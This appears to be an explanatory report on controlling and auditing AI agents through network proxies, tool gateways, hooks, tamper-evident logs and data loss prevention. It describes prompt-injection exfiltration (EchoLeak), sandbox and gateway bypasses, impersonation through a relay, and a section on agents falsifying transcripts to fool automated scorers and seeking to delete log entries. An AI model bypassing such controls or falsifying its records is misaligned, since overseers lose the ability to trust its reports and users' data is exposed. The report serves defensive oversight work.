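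Codex has stricter defaults, but two of its settings are easy to confuse. One gives commands network access, and the other applies the proxy's rules to that traffic. Turning on network access without the proxy rules gives commands unrestricted access to the internet, while the rules alone have no effect because the network is still off. With both on, the proxy blocks every outside host until the user adds some to the allowlist. Codex also keeps no central record until someone turns on its telemetry, which leaves out the text of users' prompts by default.

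OpenShell is unusual in tying each rule to a program. For example, an operator can allow a package manager to reach a package registry but block a script that the agent has just written. To stop an agent from replacing a permitted program with another one, OpenShell takes a digital fingerprint of the program on first use and refuses the connection if the fingerprint later changes. OpenShell also has optional rules about methods and paths, but by default the proxy logs requests that break them and still forwards them until the operator switches to enforcement. NVIDIA recommends starting this way to see whether the rules fit the agent's normal work. But if an operator writes a read-only rule and forgets to switch to enforcement, the proxy will log the agent's deletions without blocking them.

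Microsoft's service makes the same choice explicit for whole destinations, with its Audit and Enforced modes. Imam starts the invoice agent in Audit mode with two permitted hosts and a rule to deny everything else. Even in Enforced mode, that rule doesn't block the connections the platform itself needs, which Microsoft allows separately. Microsoft says this preview of the service isn't intended for production use.

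The NGINX design is the easiest to inspect because it combines NGINX with OpenTelemetry, a standard for recording what software does, and both are well-known open-source projects. NGINX handles both users' requests to the agent and the agent's own outgoing requests, so an auditor can connect a user's request with the outside calls that followed. The CNCF article describes a test that allowed only two websites, and it reports no attempt to bypass the proxy.

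### Permitted sites that carry data elsewhere

Allowing a broad site allows everything on it, and some default allowlists include many broad sites. The default list for Claude Code's cloud sessions has about 130 hosts and groups of hosts, including package registries and code hosts. A single entry covers every address under Amazon's main cloud domain. Any Amazon customer can rent storage there, so that entry allows traffic to an attacker's storage as well as the operator's own. The broad list lets a new user install nearly any common software without editing it. INNOQ's developer managed with 12 entries, but also gave up web search during coding tasks.

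A permitted service can also pass data to a site that isn't on the list. One example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's email and files. The security company Aim Security disclosed it in June 2025. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot leak private information without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft had limited the sites that Copilot's web page could contact, but the permitted list included one of Microsoft's own services, and the data could leave through it. Microsoft fixed the flaw and reported no harm to customers.

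EchoLeak got past an allowlist that the user's browser enforced. An agent's proxy enforces its allowlist on the network instead, but with the same list it would also have let the request through, and a log of hosts would have shown an ordinary connection to Microsoft.

TLS interception would have helped only in part. A proxy that could read the request might have caught private text, if someone had written a rule to look for that text and the agent hadn't disguised it. But it couldn't have shown where the service might send the data afterwards. To find that out, the operator has to study the service before permitting it, and again when it changes.

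Some traffic bypasses the allowlist by design. In Claude Code's cloud sessions, MCP connectors send their traffic through Anthropic's servers. Even if an operator permits only one host, the agent may still be able to reach every service with an active connector. Anthropic advises users to turn off the connectors they don't need.

### Configurations that failed silently

A proxy that blocks too little is harder to notice than one that blocks too much, because nobody's work stops. An early version of the software behind Claude Code's sandbox failed in this way. GitLab's *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing* reports that the software didn't enforce network limits if a policy listed no permitted sites, so users who chose the strictest policy got the least protection. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* says the software treated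 an instruction to block everything as "allow everything". Anthropic fixed the bug in November 2025. The researcher Aonan Guan found a second way past the sandbox, which an attacker could have combined with prompt injection to steal data. Guan says Anthropic fixed that one without announcing it.

Home-made setups can fail too. Mark Bartlett, writing for InsiderLLM, tried several ways to cut off an agent's network access on Linux computers. A standard system setting that is supposed to remove a program's network access let everything through when Bartlett applied it to a service run by an ordinary user. A firewall rule meant to restrict only the agent also interfered with other users' connections as they closed. These tests show that a configuration can look right and do nothing, but they don't show how common such failures are, because one person ran them on one version of one operating system.

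The firewall rules that INNOQ's developer wrote disappeared when the virtual machine restarted, so the developer added a small service to reload them and a flashing warning in case the service fails. A colleague suggested cutting off the network whenever the rules fail to load. That would have been safer, but the developer also reached the machine over the network and lost access when trying this. For now, if the rules don't load, the agent can reach the internet directly until somebody sees the warning.

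Most of what outsiders know about these products comes from documentation, which describes how their makers intend them to behave. Documentation is good evidence of the intended defaults, and of the weaknesses a company admits, since companies have little reason to invent flaws in their own products. But it can't show that a control works as described, or that it would stop an agent or attacker trying to get around it.

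As a basic check, Imam recommends that operators test both a permitted call and one that the policy should refuse. INNOQ's developer also tried to reach a forbidden site with the proxy settings turned off, which tests whether the firewall blocks traffic that bypasses the proxy. A test like this would probably have caught the bug in Claude Code's sandbox and the Linux setting that did nothing. It would have missed EchoLeak because the data went to a permitted destination.

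## How tool gateways work

A tool gateway receives an action such as "send email" along with the recipient and the text, so the operator can write rules about the action, not just the destination. For example, the operator might let a customer-support agent reply only to the customer who wrote in, limit it to 20 emails a day, or require a person's approval before it attaches a file.

MCP makes such rules practical by standardizing how tools are described and called. A program called an MCP server provides a list of tools, with each tool's name, description and arguments, and the agent fetches the list and chooses from it. Every call has the same format whichever agent software made it, so one gateway can check them all, as *Governed MCP* (2026) points out. But MCP doesn't require anyone to check calls, and *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (2026) warns that a description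 of how to use a tool doesn't guarantee that a particular call is authorized or safe.

The July 28 release of the Model Context Protocol (2026) made simple rules easier to enforce. Each request now carries the tool's name in its headers (the labels on a web request), so a gateway can allow or refuse a tool without reading the request's body. When a tool sends email, the recipient and text are still in the body, so a gateway that reads only headers can't distinguish a reply to a customer from a message to a stranger. Such a gateway also depends on the header and body naming the same tool.

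### One call, step by step

The software company Red Hat gives the example of Alice, a developer whose agent uses code-review tools, GitHub and a weather service through one gateway. Suppose the agent needs a list of code repositories from GitHub.

The gateway first checks who the agent is working for. When Alice logged in through her company's login system, it issued a signed token that identifies her, and the agent presents that token with each request.

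Next, when the agent asks which tools are available, the gateway looks up Alice's permissions and returns only the four she may use. An agent could still request a tool that isn't on its list, so the gateway checks permission again when the call arrives.

Filtering also helps the agent choose the right tool. In *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) found that even models with very large context windows could hold only about 600 to 800 of Alibaba Cloud's tool descriptions, while one of Alibaba Cloud's security products alone has more than 921 tools. As the list grew, a model's rate of failing to call any tool rose from 8% to 19%. Alibaba's gateway searches the catalogue and returns a few likely tools. The top 15 results included 98% of the tools needed, and choosing a tool took about a ninth of the time.

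A shorter tool list can also make an agent safer. *GatewayBench* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven gateways on 524 tasks, with up to 1,500 irrelevant tools added. Four of the gateways show the agent every tool, and the other three make it search for tools. With GPT-5.4, the stronger of the two models tested, both kinds did about equally well on ordinary tasks, but indirect attacks succeeded much less often through the gateways with search. Nearly all of the difference came from attacks planted in tools, probably because an agent can't be misled by a description it never loads, though the gateways also differ in other ways.

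The operator also has to watch for tools that change after approval. The scanner in Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* takes a digital fingerprint of each tool's description and argument list, and raises an alarm if either changes. A server could still change what a tool does without changing its description. The scanner checks for deception rather than how much a tool can do, so in Microsoft's example it finds no threat in a tool that openly offers to run any command.

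Then comes the policy decision. Microsoft's gateway runs five checks in order and stops at the first failure:

1. Is the tool on the list of forbidden tools?
2. If there is an allowlist, is the tool on it?
3. Do the arguments contain a blocked pattern, such as a credit card number?
4. Has the agent used up its budget of calls?
5. Does a person need to approve the call?

If the gateway hits an unexpected error, it refuses the call. But it skips the second check when the allowlist is empty, so listing no tools permits every tool that isn't explicitly forbidden. The pattern check can also block harmless work. One default pattern, meant to catch hidden commands, matches any text between backticks. Programmers use backticks to mark code in comments, so this pattern would stop a coding agent from posting many ordinary bug reports. The fourth check is the only one that considers earlier calls, and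 it only counts them.

If the call passes, the gateway finds a credential. For GitHub, Red Hat's gateway looks in a vault for a key stored under Alice's name and attaches it to the call. For the code-review tools, which use the company's login system, it exchanges Alice's token for one that works only on their server, so a malicious server can't use the token to reach her other services.

The gateway then forwards the call, translating it if necessary. Alibaba's gateway can turn an MCP call into a request to an older web service, and this translation typically adds no more than 0.143 milliseconds.

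The tool's response needs checking as well. *The Importance of Out-of-Band Metadata for Safe Autonomous Agents* describes a system from the data company Redpanda that screens content for injected instructions before the agent processes it. Microsoft's five checks all run before the call, so an operator who relies on them needs something else to inspect the response.

Finally, the gateway records the call. Microsoft's gateway logs the time, agent, tool, arguments, decision, reason and approval status, but not the user or the tool's response. The logged reason can be misleading. In Microsoft's tutorial, a short program replaces the human approver and approves everything except calls to two destructive tools, but the gateway still logs the reason as "Approved by human reviewer". An auditor would have to check the configuration to learn that no person was involved. Even an accurate entry is useful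 only if nobody can change it without being detected.

### Tracing actions to a task

Suppose Alice gives one agent two jobs at once, and it takes six actions across her files, chat and wiki. If the log doesn't record which job each action served, it is consistent with all 62 ways of dividing the six actions between the two jobs so that each job has at least one.

*Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (Mishra and Sharad, 2026) proves a general version of this. Ordinary logs record actions, some details of each action, and which actions caused others, but they don't record which delegation (a grant of authority from a person to an agent) each action belongs to. Two different ways of matching actions to delegations can therefore produce exactly the same log. The proof is short because this follows almost directly from the omission. Engineers often group actions by trace,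 an identifier shared by requests that led to one another, but this can't replace the missing record. One job can produce many unconnected traces, especially when the agent retries a step or hands work to sub-agents.

According to *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026), the services that carry out the actions usually check the MCP server's identity and have no information about which agent made the request.

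Mishra and Sharad propose a gateway that issues an identifier for each delegation, ties it to a verified user and attaches it to every call. When an agent starts a sub-agent, the gateway links the new delegation to the old one. It also translates each tool's operations into a few common terms, such as read, write and share, so an auditor can find out what one delegation shared outside the company without searching each tool's log.

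In simulated logs from 10,000 users and 100,000 agents, grouping by trace recovered a median of only 6% of a job's actions when each job ran several tasks in parallel across different tools, and 4% when jobs involved many retries. Methods that also used timing recovered all the actions at the median, though in the parallel test one of them missed at least a fifth of the actions for the worst 5% of jobs. In a test with sub-agents, grouping by trace also recovered everything at the median, but only because each simulated job happened to produce a single connected trace.

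The gateway was certain to recover every action it handled, because Mishra and Sharad took the correct answers from its own records. The experiment therefore measures how badly the alternatives do and can't show that the gateway works. In a small deployment that produced about 70,000 events, the new fields added 247 bytes to each record and less than 0.3 milliseconds to 95% of calls. Mishra and Sharad also counted the steps an analyst needs to answer typical questions, which fell from 6–14 to 1–3, but they didn't time real analysts.

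This gateway records calls without blocking them or checking the intent behind them. If a hijacked agent leaks a file while working for Alice, the record will correctly show that it acted under her delegation, but the auditor still has to find out whether she wanted the file sent.

Ordinary products are still far from solving this problem. WorkOS (2026), which sells login software, lists the lack of standard audit trails among MCP's main gaps for businesses. MCP's maintainers made agent identity one of five priorities in their August 2026 roadmap.

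### Traffic the gateway doesn't handle

The simulation sent 80% of calls through the gateway. If each call has an independent 80% chance of being recorded, a job of 20 calls has about a 1% chance of leaving a complete record (0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.012). At 95% coverage, the chance is still only 36%. Mishra and Sharad suggest comparing the records with a list of the tools an agent should be using, since a tool with no entries may not be covered.

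A tool gateway can cover every call an agent makes and still miss the connections those calls cause. Suppose an agent asks a tool to summarize a web page. The gateway approves the call and records the page's address. The MCP server that provides the tool then fetches the page, may follow a redirect to another site, and may send the text to a model run by a third company. The server makes these connections itself, so they bypass both the gateway and any proxy around the agent.

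An operator who runs the MCP server can put it behind a proxy with an allowlist specific to that server. The server that summarizes pages may need access to much of the web, but one that reads a calendar should need only the calendar service. If the gateway translates calls itself, as Alibaba does for older services, there is also no separate server that could make its own connections. If another company runs the server, the operator has to trust that server or not use it.

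An agent with a command line can also bypass the gateway by contacting a service directly. Withholding credentials doesn't stop it from sending data to a site that accepts data from anyone. Mishra and Sharad therefore distinguish between a library added to the agent's own software, which catches calls only on a best-effort basis, and a proxy that runs beside the agent, backed by network rules that block other routes.

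### Two designs that restrict the agent further

Redpanda's system limits what the agent can ask for. In a live demonstration, agents researched markets, recommended trades and placed orders for several clients. Each agent logged in with its own credential, which the gateway used to identify the agent's client. When an agent asked for the client's holdings, the gateway added the client's identity to the call. The agent never supplied the identity itself, so it couldn't ask for the wrong client's holdings by mistake or because someone had tricked it.

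The demonstration also sent a trade to a person for approval if its estimated value exceeded a limit that the agent couldn't see. The agent supplies that estimate, so a falsely low figure would let a large trade skip approval unless a later step compared it with the actual order. Redpanda's engineers argue that misreporting the value wouldn't work because the infrastructure checks it after the agent has finished. This is unconvincing because the check still relies on the agent's figure. The demonstration shows that the parts can work together, but it didn't measure how well they withstand attacks.

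The AgenticOS design goes further by removing the agent's ability to open a connection. The agent can send only structured messages, using functions such as "fetch this data" or "send this message", and the gateway checks every field against a fixed format. The agent first declares the sites, types of request and kinds of data its task needs. If the declaration doesn't include network access, the agent's environment contains no function for it, which is stricter than blocking an attempt.

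A series of permitted messages can still do harm. Zhao and colleagues give the example of an agent that fetches confidential data, has a model summarize it, saves the summary and uploads it. Each step may be allowed, so the system also has to analyze where data goes across the whole series. Existing software also wouldn't run in this environment without changes, and a coding agent would need to run tests, which are themselves programs that the system must confine. AgenticOS is only a proposal. Zhao and colleagues call it a "conceptual architecture" and report no prototype or measurements.

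### The case for checking inside the agent

Some engineers think a gateway is the wrong place for these checks. Security Boulevard's *Why MCP Gateways are a Bad Idea (and What to Do Instead)* recommends runtime hooks, code that the agent's own software runs whenever the agent uses a tool. A hook can check shell commands and built-in connectors as well as MCP calls. It can also read the user's request, the agent's plan and its earlier actions, which a gateway that receives only the call can't do. This context helps because exporting a customer list may be routine if the user asked for a backup but alarming if they asked for a weather forecast.

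The article also objects that gateways collect secrets in one more place, stop every agent when they fail, and are hard to impose on agents running on developers' own machines. It offers no measurements, but these are real weaknesses. The objection about secrets is weaker than it looks, though, because with hooks alone the keys stay in the agent's environment, where a hijacked agent may be able to read them.

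The main objection to hooks is that they run in the part of the system that may have been compromised. *Governed MCP* warns that an agent that controls its host program can skip checks placed in that program, because an ordinary operating system does nothing to stop it. Redpanda's engineers treat the model, the software that runs it and any outside tools as untrusted for the same reason.

Prompt injection changes what the model asks for, but a hook is separate code and still runs. It can therefore stop a hijacked model as long as the model can't alter the hook or its settings. A coding agent with a command line may be able to edit files on the computer where its hooks run, and then the operator can't rely on them.

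The table compares where each kind of check can help, assuming that the proxy doesn't use TLS interception.

| What happens | Runtime hook | Tool gateway | Network proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent calls an MCP tool | Call, arguments and conversation | Call and arguments | Destination |
| The agent runs a program that connects directly to a site | The command | Nothing | Destination |
| An MCP server contacts another site | Nothing | Nothing | Destination, if the server is also behind the proxy |
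| Someone takes over the agent's software | No longer reliable | Still works for calls sent to it | Still works |

A gateway can also have more context than its critics assume. Redpanda routes calls to the model through a separate gateway. This gateway receives the conversation, so the operator can read it there without relying on the agent's software. An attacker who controls that software could still send misleading text, but couldn't erase what had already passed through the gateway.

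It is sensible to use both the gateway and hooks in the agent's software, but to trust the gateway more. Mishra and Sharad treat information from the agent's software as a hint. If it conflicts with something the gateway has verified, the gateway's version is used, and the conflict can be logged as a warning sign. Likewise, a hook should be able to block a call that the gateway would allow, but never approve one that the gateway forbids. An attacker who disables the hook then removes a check but gains no new permissions.

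Comparing the two sets of records can also reveal gaps in either one. If the gateway logs a call that the hook missed, the hook may be disabled or broken. If the hook logs a command that contacts an outside service but the gateway has no matching entry, the agent may have bypassed the gateway. The operator can then check the proxy's log to see where the traffic went.

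## Append-only logs and tests of whether they can be trusted

Comparing a gateway's log with other records helps only if nobody has changed the log. An append-only log is one that people can add to but can't edit or shorten without detection. Most designs for agents build one with a hash function, which turns any data into a short fingerprint of fixed length. *aiAuthZ* uses SHA-256, a standard hash function with 32-byte fingerprints. Nobody knows a practical way to find two pieces of data with the same SHA-256 fingerprint.

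### Chaining the entries

In a hash chain, the fingerprint, or hash, of each entry also covers the hash of the entry before it:

h_i = H(h_(i−1), e_i)

Here e_i is an entry, h_i is its hash and H is the hash function. Because each hash feeds into the next, the last hash depends on every entry in the log.

A toy hash function multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the size of the file sent in kilobytes, and keeps the last two digits. Suppose an agent emails out three files of 12, 85 and 20 KB. Starting from 0, the log stores the hashes 12, 69 and 3. An intruder then changes the second entry from 85 KB to 5 KB to hide how much data left.

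| Entry | Size in the altered log | Hash stored in the log | Hash the auditor computes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 KB | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 5 KB (was 85 KB) | 69 | 89 |
| 3 | 20 KB | 3 | 43 |

For the second entry, the auditor computes 7 × 12 + 5 = 89, but the log has 69, so someone has tampered with the log. With this toy function, the intruder could have written 185 KB instead, which also gives 69. SHA-256 makes such a substitute practically impossible to find.

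An intruder who can write to the whole log can make the altered log consistent again by replacing the stored hashes 69 and 3 with 89 and 43. Deleting the third entry is even easier, because the hashes 12 and 69 are still correct for the two entries that remain.

To catch either trick, someone outside has to hold a checkpoint, which is the latest hash and the entry count. An auditor who noted "three entries, hash 3" would see that the hash was now 43 or that an entry was missing. *BioFirewall* (2026), a system for screening what AI agents do in genome design, accepts such a checkpoint. Without one, its chain detects accidental damage and tampering by ordinary users, but not a rewrite by an administrator.

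Cutting off the end of a log is a realistic attack because the newest entries show the break-in. Ma and Tsudik point out in *A New Approach to Secure Logging* that a central server that collects the log only occasionally won't notice the cut unless it knows how long the log should be. The time between checkpoints therefore limits how much history an attacker can delete unnoticed. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a design for robots controlled by language models, suggests a checkpoint after every privileged action in risky settings and one per mission in a simulator.

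It also matters who holds the checkpoint. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that if the operator runs the log on its own systems, anyone relying on the log still has to trust the operator. A company that stores checkpoints on a separate internal server may protect the log from a hijacked agent, but it can't prove to a customer or a court that its own administrators didn't alter the log.

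In the late 1990s, Schneier and Kelsey's *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* showed how to protect a log on a machine that is rarely in contact with a trusted one. The machine adds a code to each entry using a secret key, then replaces the key with its hash and erases the old key. A trusted machine that knows the starting key can recompute every code. An intruder finds only the current key and can't compute the earlier keys from it, and so can't forge the earlier entries.

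The scheme can't protect entries written after the takeover, because the intruder then controls what the machine logs. Schneier and Kelsey add that if a fast, reliable connection to a trusted machine is always available, the simplest solution is to send each entry there as soon as it is written. Most gateways should have such a connection. Cryptography also can't stop someone from deleting a log, so Schneier and Kelsey recommend write-once media such as a recordable CD or a paper printout. Ge (2026), in *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems*, suggests a modern equivalent, cloud storage that blocks overwriting.

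### Short proofs from long logs

To check an old entry in a hash chain against the latest checkpoint, an auditor has to recompute every hash in between. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, estimated that this could require 800 MB of data for one randomly chosen entry in a log of 80 million. They cut it to 3 KB by building on an older structure, the Merkle tree.

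In a Merkle tree, the logging program hashes each entry, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until a single hash, the root, is left. The root serves as the checkpoint for the whole log.

An inclusion proof shows that a particular entry is in the log. In a log of eight entries, the proof for the first entry consists of three hashes: one for the second entry, one covering the third and fourth, and one covering the last four. The auditor hashes the first entry, combines the result with each of these in turn, and checks that the final hash matches the root. Doubling the log adds one hash to the proof, so a proof for a log of a million entries (about 2²⁰) takes about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

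A consistency proof shows that the log has only grown since an earlier checkpoint. Suppose an auditor kept the root from when the log had four entries, and the log now has eight. The log's operator supplies one hash covering the four new entries. If combining that hash with the old root gives the new root, the first four entries are unchanged and in the same order. Other lengths can need more hashes, but a log of a million entries never needs more than 21.

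Certificate Transparency uses both kinds of proof. It is a system of public logs for the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. If a company issues a certificate for a bank's website to an impostor, the bank can find it in the logs and have it revoked. In *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, Laurie, Messeri and Stradling explain that a log returns a signed, dated receipt for each certificate it accepts. If the log later can't prove that the certificate is included, the receipt is evidence against the log's operator. The long-term aim is for browsers to reject any certificate that isn't in a log, which gives everyone a reason to log theirs. A gateway that holds the only copy of a password creates a similar incentive, because a call that skips the gateway and its log won't work.

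A dishonest log operator can still show one version to one user and another to everyone else, with valid proofs for both. Laurie and colleagues therefore tell users to treat each log as a trusted third party. Crosby and Wallach propose that auditors compare the checkpoints they received, or that the log's operator publish them. They also point out that tampering can't be detected if nobody examines the log. Website owners have their own reasons to check certificate logs, but an agent's log is usually private, so its operator has to find outsiders willing to keep checkpoints and ask for proofs.

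### Unaltered, complete and true

A log is unaltered if its entries haven't changed since they were written. It is complete if every relevant action has an entry, and true if the entries describe what happened. Hash chains and Merkle trees deal only with alteration. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design that uses them for agents' records, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals because it can't guarantee that every event reaches the recorder.

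*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) illustrates the problem with an invented firm that says "a person approves every external email". To make this checkable, the firm must specify the policy, the period, the records, who writes each record, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The narrower claim is that before the agent sent any email with an attachment outside the firm in March, a signed-in person had approved it, and the approval listed the recipient and the attachment's hash. The auditor compares the agent's log with an approval server's records and with the log of a mail gateway that every external email must pass through.

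| Email | What the records show | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Sent on March 4 | All three records agree, and a person approved it | Complies |
| Sent on March 6 | The gateway delivered it. A user confirmed it in the agent's chat window, but the server has no approval | Breaks the policy, so the claim is false |
| A third email | The server's records for that hour are lost | Undecidable |
| A fourth email | The gateway delivered it from the agent's account, but the agent's log has no entry | Undecidable, because others share the account |

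The agent's log in the last case carries a valid signature and an intact hash chain, which reveal nothing about the missing entry.

Zhao proves that an agent's own log can never be enough to support a claim such as "every email the agent sent was approved." Suppose the log lists two emails, both approved. The agent may have sent only those two, or it may also have sent an unapproved email and left it out. The log is identical in both cases, so no rule based only on the log can determine whether the claim is true. Disproving the claim is easier, since it takes only one unapproved email and a complete record of approvals. Supporting it takes a record that the agent doesn't write and that no email can bypass. A chokepoint is well placed to provide one, as long as emails have no other way out.

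Real agent software often produces incomplete records. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined 16 agent frameworks, and in every one the framework's own software was the only source of the record. Three kept an append-only log, and the other 13 kept nothing an outsider could check. In 19 of 28 runs, SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, left some of the tool calls the model had requested out of its record, even though nobody had tampered with the software. It had refused those calls and recorded neither the request nor the refusal.

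The team also added a hash chain to another coding agent's record and made the software falsify the record as it wrote it. The software left out one of the model's replies in 14 runs and added a made-up sentence in 14 others. The chain still passed verification in all 28. By majority vote, human readers recognized 37% of the records that the team had altered and wrongly suspected 10% of the intact ones.

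A second, independent record worked far better. Dai and colleagues made a logging proxy the only route by which each agent could send anything out, and separately recorded which programs ran and which files changed. They checked these records against the agent software's own, and vice versa. Using rules fixed in advance, they caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms about altered or invented entries on 84 intact records. The model provider's stored copies of all 708 model calls also matched the proxy's, so an outsider could have checked the operator too.

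These results are encouraging, but the method needed adjustment. In an earlier round, the comparison flagged 37 of 115 intact records under the exceptions chosen beforehand. After the team added more exceptions, it flagged only one, so anyone adopting the method should expect some tuning. A model that knew the rules also found a gap and slipped 35 invented entries through it. A one-line fix stopped all 50 attempts in the next round. The tasks lasted at most seven minutes, and many agents now work for much longer.

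The experiment also showed a limit of monitoring traffic. In 11 runs, the agent software reported to the model that a failed test had passed, and wrote the same false result in its own record. The proxy's log contained the false result too, because the software had sent it to the model. Only the separate record of how the test program had ended showed that the test had failed.

### When the chokepoint records the wrong agent

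A chokepoint can also write a false record. In *Can the Audit Trail Be Trusted?*, Alzahrani and Alaskar (2026) tested Connexin, a multi-agent system they had built for clinical research. A worker agent and a reviewer agent each run in a separate container on a separate network. All messages between them pass through a relay, which checks who may send what to whom and keeps the log. Connexin had passed its own tests, but those checked only whether it worked as intended.

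The researchers then assumed that an attacker had taken over the worker, and wrote 12 kinds of attack to run 100 times each. Eleven of them applied to the original version, which blocked all 500 attempts to get around the relay or break its routing rules. But the other 600 attempts all succeeded, including attempts to impersonate the reviewer, read other agents' messages, read the log and reach the internet.

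The relay took the sender's name from the message itself. In all 100 impersonations, it delivered the forged message and logged it under the reviewer's name. When the worker read another agent's mailbox, the relay recorded nothing. An investigator relying on this log would have blamed the reviewer for the forged messages. Alzahrani and Alaskar argue that such a log is worse than none because it leads to confident mistakes.

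The repair took about 80 lines of code. Each agent received its own secret token, and the relay identified the sender by the token instead of the name in the message. The team also restricted who could read mailboxes and the log, and removed the route to the internet. The new version blocked all 1,200 attacks. For every attempted impersonation, it logged the worker as the sender, alongside the name the worker had claimed.

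| | Original relay | Repaired relay |
|---|---|---|
| Successful impersonations | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Log entries naming the real sender | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Median delay added to a 1 KB message | 0.29 ms | 0.53 ms |
| Messages per second with 16 senders | 706 | 651 |

The added delay hardly matters because the agents checked their mailboxes only every half second and a message typically took about 265 ms to arrive anyway.

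The experiment used a scripted attacker and no language model, so it shows what a hijacked agent could do, but not what one would do. It involved only two agents on one computer, and the team didn't attack the relay itself. Still, any gateway that lets agents state their own names could easily have the same flaw, and fixing it takes little effort.

### Two statements about the July 2026 runs

During the July 2026 test runs that led to the break-in at Hugging Face, some of OpenAI's agents tried to falsify the records of their actions. They wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had reached their answers. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts it evaluated (about 7%) had been falsified in places. OpenAI said that no attempt it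 had observed "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see".

METR's figure covers transcripts that OpenAI supplied, nearly all from July 7 onward, of agents that had joined an unauthorized message board. It isn't an estimate for OpenAI's agents in general. All the falsification METR found was small in scale, and most of it looked like testing. METR used AI models to search the transcripts and knows they missed some cases, so the true share in this group is probably higher.

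OpenAI's statement comes from its own review, which also included past training runs. The statement covers only the attempts OpenAI noticed and only the logs its graders and monitors use. OpenAI doesn't specify which logs those are.

Both statements could be true if the graders and monitors worked from different records than METR did. METR also found that OpenAI's version of the test never used a model to check how agents had reached their answers, so there was no such grader to fool. But METR thought such a grader would probably have read the same transcripts METR did. METR hadn't seen OpenAI's report before publishing and didn't try to confirm the report's claims, so the question remains open. OpenAI and METR broadly agree that the agents were trying to fool automated scorers, not people.

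An append-only log wouldn't have prevented this, because the entries were already false when they were logged. Agents also looked for ways to remove earlier entries, which an append-only log is meant to expose, but METR saw no sign that they had succeeded by July 13. Preparing the falsification left traces in the same transcripts that METR could look for. An independent record of the commands that actually ran would have made the search easier, provided the agents couldn't reach it too.

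### What to record, and who may read it

Ge recommends recording the arguments, result and time of each tool call, along with the agent's identity. Zhao's example shows that the record should also include an identifier shared by all the systems handling an action, any approval the action required, and the version of the policy in force. Refused requests are also worth recording against the agent that really made them, since a burst of refusals may be the first sign that an agent has been hijacked.

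Such detailed records are useful to thieves as well as investigators. A tool call may include a patient's medical history, and a result may include a password. A secret logged by accident is hard to remove from an append-only log, because deleting an entry looks like tampering.

*aiAuthZ* deals with this by storing the sensitive contents separately in encrypted form, while the chain covers only their hashes and the decisions. After a set period, the system erases the contents and adds an entry recording the erasure. An auditor can still verify the chain and confirm that the agent made a call and what the gateway decided. Erasing the contents doesn't remove copies that someone made earlier. A plain hash can also reveal a short value such as a phone number, because anyone can hash every possible number and compare the results.

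Another approach, from Crosby and Wallach, lets the log's operator delete old entries under an agreed rule and prove that it deleted nothing else. Storing less in the first place is safer still. *AuthGuard-R* advises keeping only the evidence an investigation needs, encrypting sensitive fields, and limiting access by role.

Agents generally shouldn't be able to read the log, let alone change it. In the original version of Connexin, the hijacked worker read the full log on every attempt and could see what all the other agents were doing. Ge found that the open-source agent OpenClaw kept its logs in an ordinary folder as of March 2026, so a compromised agent could overwrite or delete them.

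Schneier and Kelsey's scheme can limit which entries an auditor reads. Each entry has its own encryption key, which depends partly on the type of entry, so the trusted machine can give an auditor the keys to delivery records but not to customers' messages. These keys let the auditor read entries but not alter them undetected.

### Record-keeping rules

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. After an amendment in July 2026, this requirement applies from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. Whether an agent counts as high-risk depends on its use or on the product it is part of, so many coding agents will probably fall outside the rule. Zhao points out that Article 12 doesn't specify which records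 would settle a particular claim, or who should write them.

More detailed guidance is still in draft. A July 2026 NIST draft on documenting AI covers only datasets and models and leaves whole systems for later, so it has no place to describe an approval step or a gateway's rules. Another NIST draft, from August, covers evaluating AI systems. International and European standards on logging are nearly finished.

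A September 2026 draft on identity for AI agents from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, requires audit records that reveal tampering. It also states that a confirmation in an agent's own interface doesn't count as authorization. But its minimum list of fields includes the action requested without details such as an email's recipient, so an auditor with only those fields could confirm that the agent had asked to send an email, but not where it went. *Agent Flight Recorder* mentions a separate IETF draft that defines a hash-chained format for agents' logs. Neither draft creates legal duties.

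Zhao recommends that future guidance name a second, independent writer, such as a gateway or an approval server, for every kind of consequential action, and have operators routinely compare the two records.

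## What data loss prevention and traffic decryption have shown in the field

Data loss prevention (DLP) software scans a company's outgoing emails, uploads and web requests, and flags or blocks those that seem to contain confidential data. An operator can also run it at an agent's proxy or tool gateway, so its record on employees' traffic is a useful guide to what inspecting an agent's traffic can achieve.

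### How DLP recognizes sensitive data

The simplest method is to search for patterns. A payment card number usually has 16 digits, and the last is a check digit calculated from the others, so software can look for 16-digit numbers with the right check digit. One in ten random numbers passes this test, so an order number or tracking code can easily cause a false alarm. Patterns work for data with a fixed format, such as card numbers and many kinds of access key, but not for something like a merger plan, which has no fixed format.

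To protect a particular document, the software can store its hash as a fingerprint. The fingerprint finds exact copies and almost never matches a different file, but it misses a copy in which even one character has changed. Companies can also fingerprint individual values, such as their own customers' account numbers, so the software ignores numbers that only look similar.

Partial fingerprints can find excerpts but can miss paraphrases. The sentence "The merger with Acme closes on Friday" contains five runs of three words, from "the merger with" to "closes on Friday". The software stores a hash of each run. If someone changes "Friday" to "Monday", four of the five still match. "The Acme deal completes at the end of the week" means much the same but matches none of them.

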